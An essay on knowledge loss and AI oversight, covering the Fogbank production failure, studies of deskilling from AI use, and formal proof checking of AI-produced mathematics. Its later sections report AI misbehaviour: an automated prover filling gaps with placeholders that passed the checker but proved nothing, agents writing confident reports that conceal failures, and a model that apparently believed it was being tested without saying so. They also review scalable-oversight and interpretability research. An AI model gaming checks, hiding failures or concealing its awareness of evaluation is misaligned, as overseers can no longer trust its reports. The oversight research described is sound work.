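Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until about 1990. The government later dismantled the production line and kept only a small pilot plant for test batches. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided it needed more Fogbank to refurbish a submarine warhead.

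GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the weapons agency had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. The agency recognised the danger and made a sensible plan. It would open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material in case they failed.

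The agency did not carry out any part of this plan properly. The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site had also lost much of its experience of managing construction. The pilot plant stopped work in 2003 when the agency moved the money to other programmes. After work resumed in 2004, staff found that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they had time for fewer trials than planned.

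The agency had set aside the substitute at the start because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which gave the problem priority across the weapons laboratories and factories, but this effort failed too. The first refurbished warhead was ready a year late, in September 2008. These problems cost $69 million. About $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on reviving the substitute, which improved simulations had made easier to assess. The other $24 million kept an assembly plant in Texas on standby, partly so that its technicians would keep their skills.

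Los Alamos explained the failure in a 2009 article in its own journal, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their modern purification method removed too much of an impurity that the warheads needed. The original method happened to leave a little of it behind, and a later production step depended on its effect. The original makers had never recorded this because they did not know it. Once the new team understood the cause, they added the impurity deliberately and measured it in every batch.

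The agency denied that it had forgotten anything. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's reply, which describes the difficulties as normal for any new production line but concedes that the departure of experienced staff complicated the work. In a separate comment, the Center argued that poor planning and management had done at least as much harm as the lack of trained workers. The dates support this, since the plant opened a year late and the warhead was also a year late. Bad management delayed the relearning, but the agency had set aside two years for it because the people who knew the process had gone.

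### Why the records were incomplete

An organisation writes down the steps it knows it is taking. Steps it doesn't know about continue only as long as people keep using the same equipment and supplies in the same way. At Y-12, the impurity got into each batch of the old Fogbank without anyone planning it, and this part of the process ended when production stopped.

The weapons designers knew they had this judgement, even if they could not write it down, so a young physicist could still learn it from them. But an apprentice at Y-12 could not have learned about the impurity by asking, and even interviews with every retired worker might not have revealed it. The only reliable way to preserve a detail that workers may not know about is to keep making the product.

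The same could happen to the lens grinders in the imagined region of 2060. Suppose a mineral in their workshop's water improves the polish, but nobody knows it. The workshop closes, and thirty years later their grandchildren open a new one in another town. They follow the manual exactly, but their lenses come out hazy because the water there lacks the mineral.

Thorough records still help a great deal. Workers at Colorado's Rocky Flats plant, which has also closed, made thousands of weapon components and documented every process in detail. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), those documents now help its staff make better decisions about producing the same components. The laboratory is praising its own archive, but the claim is plausible because its staff already work with the same materials and can fill gaps in the instructions. Japanese ironworkers and potters did much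 the same with a Dutch manual on casting cannon.

The Fogbank team also recovered what had been lost, about eight years after the decision to restart production, and ended up understanding the material better than its original makers had. The team had a pilot plant, plenty of money and several laboratories of scientists in related fields. A region of two million people would have far less of all these. But secrecy limited how many people could learn about Fogbank or read the records, and a sheltered community would have no reason to keep its pharmacy or lens grinding secret.

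### Recordings, simulators and AI tutors

Los Alamos now tries to preserve know-how before people leave. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests there, told the laboratory's magazine that knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". Over eight years, a team has made more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement, explaining how they worked and why they made certain decisions. The laboratory has launched Terrier, an AI chatbot that searches more than two million classified documents. Laboratory staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the whole archive. Terrier returns results from the documents instead of composing a general reply, so users can check the original.

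Better access to documents has not clearly shortened the apprenticeship. The laboratory estimates that a new package of organised reading saves each engineer on one warhead project 55 hours of searching. But one of its physicists says that people in weapons design physics still take five to ten years to become truly productive. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said the same three decades ago. These are rough estimates, and the work may have become harder since.

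A tool like Terrier could not have found the missing fact about Fogbank, because no document contained it. But the original scientists had noted production failures similar to the later ones, and a system that had processed all their reports could have alerted the new team to this early on, which might have saved some time.

Filmed interviews preserve what experts can explain, if somebody asks the right questions. Filming people at work preserves more, including habits they don't notice. Unlike earlier archives, AI can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. A program might learn to tell clean surfaces from unclean ones from thousands of photographs that skilled workers had sorted. A community would have to collect the photographs while it still had skilled workers. The program would also miss anything that nobody had thought to photograph or measure, as nobody had measured the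 impurity in Fogbank.

Simulators are limited in a similar way, because they give apprentices plenty of safe practice but include only the causes their makers understood. An apprentice trained on a perfect simulation of Fogbank's official process would have made the same useless, overly pure material.

An AI tutor could combine documents, films and simulations with the know-how of many masters, correct each pupil's mistakes and go on teaching after the last human expert had died. But with no practitioners left, people would struggle to tell whether the tutor was right. They could find out by making the product and testing it, which is easy for a lens but might take twenty years for an artificial hip.

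AI systems that ran their own experiments might also find a missing ingredient much faster than the Fogbank team did, but people in the community might not learn how to investigate the next failure.

A sheltered community could guard against this by practising without help. Its apprentices might, for example, make a batch of antibiotics once a year from their own manuals, without the AI tutor or outside supplies. If the batch failed, the community would discover the gap in its knowledge while it still had people who might be able to fill it. Such exercises would take workers and equipment away from other jobs, and a council short of money might cancel them, as the NNSA did with its pilot plant in 2003.

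## Skills lost by people who use AI

People can lose skills even when they aren't cut off from others and their experts are still alive. Doctors, programmers and students now use AI every day, and some may be losing abilities that a sheltered community would keep.

An experienced doctor who lets a machine look for tumours may get worse at finding them herself, and a student who has always had the machine may never learn how. People may also stop needing a skill, as most did with shoeing horses. So far, the evidence that AI can keep people from learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget.

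### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video and mark anything suspicious. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

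Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which matters because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and only 15% of younger ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other objections that doctors published. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

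The doctors were also busier, so they may have looked less carefully. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. That difference could also be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill had changed.

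### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

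| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group did measurably better or worse than at the start. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last stage. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

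Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. If so, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but still knew what an adenoma looks like.

Pedersen's team also describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after they began using it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, though the doctors may simply have improved with three more years of practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

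### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI stops people from learning a new skill. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. All could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution.

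Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27 and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI had run into three errors and learned something by fixing them, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one.

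The quiz tested whether people could read code, find its faults and understand the ideas behind it, all of which a person needs to do to check an AI system's work. It left out writing code, which AI can do. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and the programmers had no job that depended on knowing Trio. They also used a chat assistant, not an agent that does the whole task. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from such agents, but they did not test this.

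Researchers had trouble keeping AI out of the comparison group. In two early trials, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers had to change recruitment platforms and watch recordings of people's screens. A school in a sheltered community might have similar trouble if its pupils could reach an AI system from home.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

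Programmers with the assistant used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
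| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people who had the AI find their errors were the slowest and learned the least. Those who asked it only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it do everything, but scored far higher. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the most curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

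Larger experiments show a similar pattern. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant, then did three problems with no help. Those who had practised with AI solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

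In the reading experiment, people who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, while those who had not used it answered 89% correctly. The AI users also skipped more questions. People do not forget how to read in fifteen minutes, so the experiments probably measured a loss of effort and practice more than a loss of ability. Participants were paid the same whether or not their answers were correct. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so they do not know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

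*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when each request cost less, and that those who asked did worse after the assistant was removed. A community that wanted some contact with AI could make answers expensive and hints free.

Researchers can be more confident that the type of help matters when they, rather than users, decide which type each person gets. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later unaided exam. Another group used the same model, which had been instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better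 in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

AI can also leave people more skilled. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant to study with, and those people scored higher on a supervised test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had asked the assistant to write for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a trial with 968 people, Kumar and colleagues had participants practise writing empathetic responses themselves while an AI system judged their attempts and advised them. The participants improved substantially.

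### Two years of homework

These experiments lasted minutes or weeks. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county over 30 months. The share using AI rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. Because students started at different times, the economists could compare how each student's results changed after they began using AI with how results changed among students who never used it.

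After six months of AI use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores in monthly exams, which students took without AI, had fallen by 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and university fell by about as much, but the full loss took two years to appear, so a one-term experiment would have missed most of it.

About 81% of the students who used AI got high marks on their homework and finished it faster than any student who didn't use AI, so they were probably copying the answers. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little skill, although their earlier results had been no better.

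The students chose when to start using AI, so a teenager who was losing interest in school might have taken it up and also fallen behind for other reasons. Strömberg and colleagues have to assume that users' and non-users' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. The loss is so large that only a very strong hidden cause could explain all of it. Five months of AI use lowered exam scores by around 25% in early 2023 but by only around 16% in June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

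Fan wrote in May 2026 that no study yet justified a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the careful experiments were small and the large data sets did not measure learning. The Chinese study appeared a month later and covers 90% of the secondary-school students in a county of more than a million people. But it covers only one county, and its exams test knowledge that students may not need as adults.

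### Go players after AlphaGo

In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a program stronger than any human to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals played markedly better after such programs appeared. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves tended to be good.

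The judge was the same kind of program the players had been studying, so some of the improvement may be imitation, though imitating a much stronger player is still a good way to win at Go.

Go players had more reason to learn than the Chinese students did. They can't consult a program during a tournament, so they have to know anything they want to use there. When they study with a program, they can see within seconds how much a move has hurt their position, and their income depends on winning. The students got marks for homework answers they did not have to understand, at least until the exam. A community could copy the Go players' conditions by letting apprentices study with AI and regularly testing them without it.

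Professionals now play better, but they still cannot overrule the programs, which remain far stronger. Inspectors could likewise learn a great deal from an AI-run frontier and still be unable to judge its most advanced work.

### Does supervising AI weaken the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator practises less and knows less about what is happening. The operator is then least prepared when something goes wrong and a person has to step in.

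AI agents may make this worse because they produce more than anyone can read and keep asking for permission to continue. Users tire of the requests and approve them without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programmers became so distant from the code that they struggled to fix even simple problems.

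The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. The research it cites links automation to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance, and finds that supervisors take shortcuts. That makes the argument plausible, but supervisors may take shortcuts because they have too much to read, not because they have lost skill. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to plant errors in an AI system's work. They could then see whether people who had supervised the system for months caught fewer errors than similar people who had spent those months doing the work themselves.

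*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Rani et al., 2026) reports that participants judged claims more accurately with AI help, but their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined over several weeks. The study had no group that worked without AI for the whole period, so boredom or harder items could explain the decline.

The argument is strongest for beginners. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study did worst at finding faults in code, and someone who never learns to find faults will be a poor reviewer, however alert they are. Expertise matters less where people can check a result without it, as they can with some mathematical proofs.

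Mitchell and colleagues want AI developers to build in pauses that make supervisors think, and employers to rotate supervisors and give them time to practise the underlying work. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the information scientist Kevin Crowston proposes that society keep some "non-negotiable" skills, such as checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. These skills would help any citizen question an AI system's answer, but an inspector at a drug factory would also need to know chemistry.

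### Dependence compared with isolation

Dependence can erode a skill much faster than isolation does. The Chinese students' exam scores fell within six months, but the Tasmanians kept making bone tools for thousands of years after the sea cut them off.

Skills lost through dependence on AI are easier to recover at first than skills lost through isolation. The Chinese students still have teachers and textbooks and could start doing their own homework at any time, whereas the Polar Inuit had to wait for migrants to bring back the kayak. But after about forty years, most people who learned without AI will have retired, and a dependent society could be as short of human teachers as an isolated one.

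Henrich's equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of partial dependence on AI. In the Chinese county, about four in five students used AI, and about four in five of those seem to have copied their homework, so roughly a third of all students still did their own. If a craft lost two-thirds of its learners in this way, the highest ratio of α to β it could sustain would fall by about 1, compared with 6.7 for the community of ten million cut off from a world of eight billion. By this measure, isolation does far more damage as long as a good share of people keep practising. But if nearly everyone lets AI do the work, the number of learners could fall close to zero.

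A sheltered community that kept AI out of its workshops and schools would keep its members practising their skills. Its surgeons would find tumours and its programmers would fix errors without AI. But its inspectors would have little experience of the AI systems they had to judge. They might not know, for example, that an AI agent can write a confident report that conceals a failure.

Experience using AI would not be enough on its own for an inspector to catch its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which regular users of ChatGPT took its fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. An inspector would need to know enough about AI to suspect a mistake and enough about the work to notice it.

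The community could train its inspectors at home without AI, then send them to work at the frontier for a few years. It makes sense to train them first because the best evidence of harm concerns people who are still learning. Inspectors may also benefit from long periods without AI. In the colonoscopy studies, Polish doctors who alternated from day to day between working with and without AI found fewer adenomas when unaided, while Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using AI altogether. Nobody has tested this rotation over a whole career.

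Some inspectors might not want to come back. Those who returned would be a small group with a rare combination of skills, like the interpreters at Nagasaki. The community would have to keep training successors even in years when the inspections found nothing wrong.

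## Mathematics and the checking of AI results

An inspector's job would be much easier if a computer could check whether the frontier's results were right. Mathematicians can already check proofs this way. In 2026 AI systems settled problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so mathematics is a good test of whether people can check work they could not have done themselves.

### How a proof checker works

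A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Many mathematicians use one called Lean. Someone writes the theorem and then its proof, step by step, in Lean's language. A small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, whether a professor or an AI system wrote it.

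The kernel can contain a mistake that lets a false proof through, and Lean has had one such bug. People can guard against this by running a second checker that somebody else wrote. But no checker can verify that the theorem as written matches what its author meant.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, gives a two-line example of a formal statement that looks right but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

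Someone would soon discover that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone defined a type of object so narrowly that nothing qualified, a program could prove almost anything about "all" such objects in a line or two, and Lean would accept the proof. Only a reader who knew what the definition was supposed to mean would notice the mistake.

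Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a council that asked only whether a result came with Lean code would be misled.

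### A counterexample that students can test

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that inputs far apart would give different outputs too.

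On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map that breaks this rule, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map turns three numbers (x, y, z) into three others, and its Jacobian is −2 everywhere. The last of its three outputs is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, which is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 for the input (1, −1.5, 6.5) and also 0 for (0, 0, −0.25). The other two outputs also match, so two different inputs give the same result, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions.

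The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. Finding the map was much harder. Seemingly, more than 1,300 separate quantities had to cancel out, so he thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result in a different proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

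A student can therefore be certain of a result that generations of experts missed, but the arithmetic does not explain why the map works. Mathematicians found an explanation afterwards. A cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be factored into a linear expression and a quadratic one in three different ways, and the map is a disguised form of that multiplication, so three inputs can share one output. Even so, Tao wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one remarkable step.

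### A proof that needed expert readers

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He knew of grids in which the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that, for any fixed ε above zero, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements that reach n^(1+ε) pairs for one particular ε.

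Nobody could check that by drawing the points. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) work out an example where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. They chose it for simplicity and did not try to make ε as large as possible. A square grid already gives about two unit-distance pairs per point, and their formula guarantees more only once the number of points has about 10³⁷ digits.

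People had to follow the argument instead, and it relied on algebraic number theory, which had developed for quite different purposes. In the *Remarks*, nine mathematicians verified the proof, shortened it and made it more general. The original used many prime numbers, and after reading it Will Sawin realised that one was enough. Improving a proof in this way is strong evidence of understanding it, and better evidence than merely finding no mistake.

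The nine had the background to recognise which of the model's ideas were already in the literature. Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that the proof became knowledge others could build on only because a community with that background existed. He adds that formal checking "does not replace human mathematical capacity; it consumes it". When one team used an automated system to write the proof in Lean, the system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team finished a version by assuming two deep theorems without proof.

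Park published his essay in July, and by autumn AI agents were writing far longer proofs in Lean with little human labour. His point now applies mainly to the people who must decide whether the statement being proved is the right one.

### Forty-three million lines

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and every finite group breaks down into "simple" groups, much as molecules break down into atoms. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of these simple groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

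Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. They finished in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were misprints, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. They took another route, and the list of groups did not change.

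Many of the people who built the original proof have retired or died, and some of what they knew about its weak spots was never published. The Lean version does not depend on their memories. The makers of Fogbank left a necessary impurity out of their records because they did not know about it, but Lean's kernel would reject a proof with a missing step. For a sheltered community that wanted to preserve mathematics, a formal proof is a much more dependable archive than a manual.

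Axiom's proof is also far too long to read, but according to Buzzard's Xena post, anyone who wants to know what Axiom proved has to check only about 5,600 lines of definitions. At 200 lines a day, that would take about a month, while the whole proof would take nearly 600 years. Lean has made the job manageable, but 17 days after Axiom's announcement, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

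He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem from them. This is good evidence that they contain no careless slips, since a wrong definition of one group would probably have made the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

### Whether an answer is enough

Checking a proof also does not show whether the theorem is worth knowing. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks. The declaration, which Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After a major problem is solved, mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying the solution, until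 a student can learn it from a textbook. The signatories feared that mathematics would lose its "human transmission chain" if answers came too fast for this work. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He agrees, though, that people learn from trying. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, whose differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. This never led him to a proof, but it helped him understand the topic much better when a teacher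 later covered it.

Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but because Gowers did not know this, he learned just as much from trying it. Children in a sheltered community could learn from problems that AI had already solved, as long as they tried them before looking up the answers. Judging by the Chinese students who copied their homework, many would need a reason to try first.

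Other mathematicians think AI can add to understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that people can study and generalise a readable proof produced by AI, as the nine did. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians have always used theorems they did not fully understand. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become very good at proving theorems and little else.

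AI already does some of the explaining. Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot and had it confirm several calculations. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find what is wrong with it, then reads the argument critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because different models' errors are not independent.

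Tao and Idrissi learned mathematics before these tools existed, so they can tell when an explanation makes no sense. Their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to people who learned the subject mainly from AI.

### Conduct without a proof checker

The inspectors of an AI-run frontier would mostly ask questions outside mathematics, such as whether a drug will harm people in ten years or whether an AI agent did what its instructions intended. Nobody can fully state such questions in Lean, and the answers depend on facts about the world.

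Parts of some questions can be written that way. A programmer can prove, for example, that a program never changes files outside one folder. Park proposes that AI systems doing consequential reasoning should have to state their most important claims in a form that a machine can check. He accepts that a valid proof may still rest on a false premise or answer a badly framed question. If a hospital records the wrong dose, for instance, a valid proof that the recorded dose is safe will be useless.

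For everything else, a weaker judge has to assess a stronger system's work without a kernel. One proposal is to have two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper by Akbir Khan and colleagues, tested this with debaters who could read a story that the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. But the debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program had verified, so the judges had some evidence they could trust. The judges would also have been able to understand the story if they had been given it.

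In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) had AI models of varying strength play four games that represent oversight. They used the results to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about ten points out of eleven. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger system.

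| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The stronger side was playing to win, and a system that was trying to cooperate should be easier to oversee. Even so, the figures are far below the near-certainty that Lean provides, and they fall further as the gap between the two sides widens.

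Better methods might raise them, and Anthropic's AI agents have already been looking for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. But an overseer who relied on one of the agents' methods would be trusting AI systems to have designed it well.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Inspectors could also look inside the AI system. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. The tool starts as two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to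 carry information about the activation.

Anthropic used the tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings by other methods, which was necessary because the tool's training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand.

Such tools are becoming more important because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that people therefore learn less from reading a model's answers and written reasoning. His team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but now focuses on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations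 into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's researchers had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, as Smith and his co-authors explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that networks are far more legible than researchers had feared, and he says people can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, even in very large models. If he is right, inspectors would have much better material, but they would still have to work out what billions of understandable parts do together.

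### What a sheltered community could keep

To oversee AI systems, a community would need access to them, tools to examine them, people trained to interpret the findings, and the authority to act.

Even mathematicians can lack access to the computers they need to check a proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer did not have enough memory for the 13 million lines. He told the company that he could make no claims until he had seen the proof compile, so it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A sheltered community that borrowed its computers from the frontier would have to trust the systems it was inspecting. Park wants public institutions to have their own access to models, data and experiments, but the region's council could get this only if whoever ran the frontier agreed.

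Proof checkers are the tools most likely to remain usable. The community could keep its own copy of Lean, and a kernel from 2026 could still check a proof written in 2100, provided the proof was in the language that kernel accepts. Tools for reading a model's activations would not last as long. Anthropic's translator consists of two altered copies of the model it examines, so the community would need the full model to build one and would need to build another for each new design.

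Trained people would be harder to keep than software. Park describes researchers who analyzed a small neural network that had learned clock arithmetic. They found that it turned addition into rotation around a circle, which they could see only because they already knew the relevant mathematics. The region's two million people would be about one in 4,000 of the world's population, so if 4,000 people worldwide could follow a proof like the one about unit distances, the region's proportional share would be one person.

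A sheltered population could train more than its share of mathematicians, since mathematics needs little equipment and its textbooks are unusually complete. But it would have to pay for students whose work AI could do faster, and universities are already cutting back for other reasons. According to Park, George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half.

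Understanding a subject does not give people authority over it. The Fields medallists understood the new results as well as anyone, and thousands of colleagues supported their declaration, but OpenAI released its 722 papers the following month.

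## Proposals for human territories beside an AI economy

Several writers have proposed setting aside territory for people in a future with very capable AI. They mostly wanted to protect people's lives or freedom, and said little about how the residents would keep up their skills and institutions.

### A reserved planet

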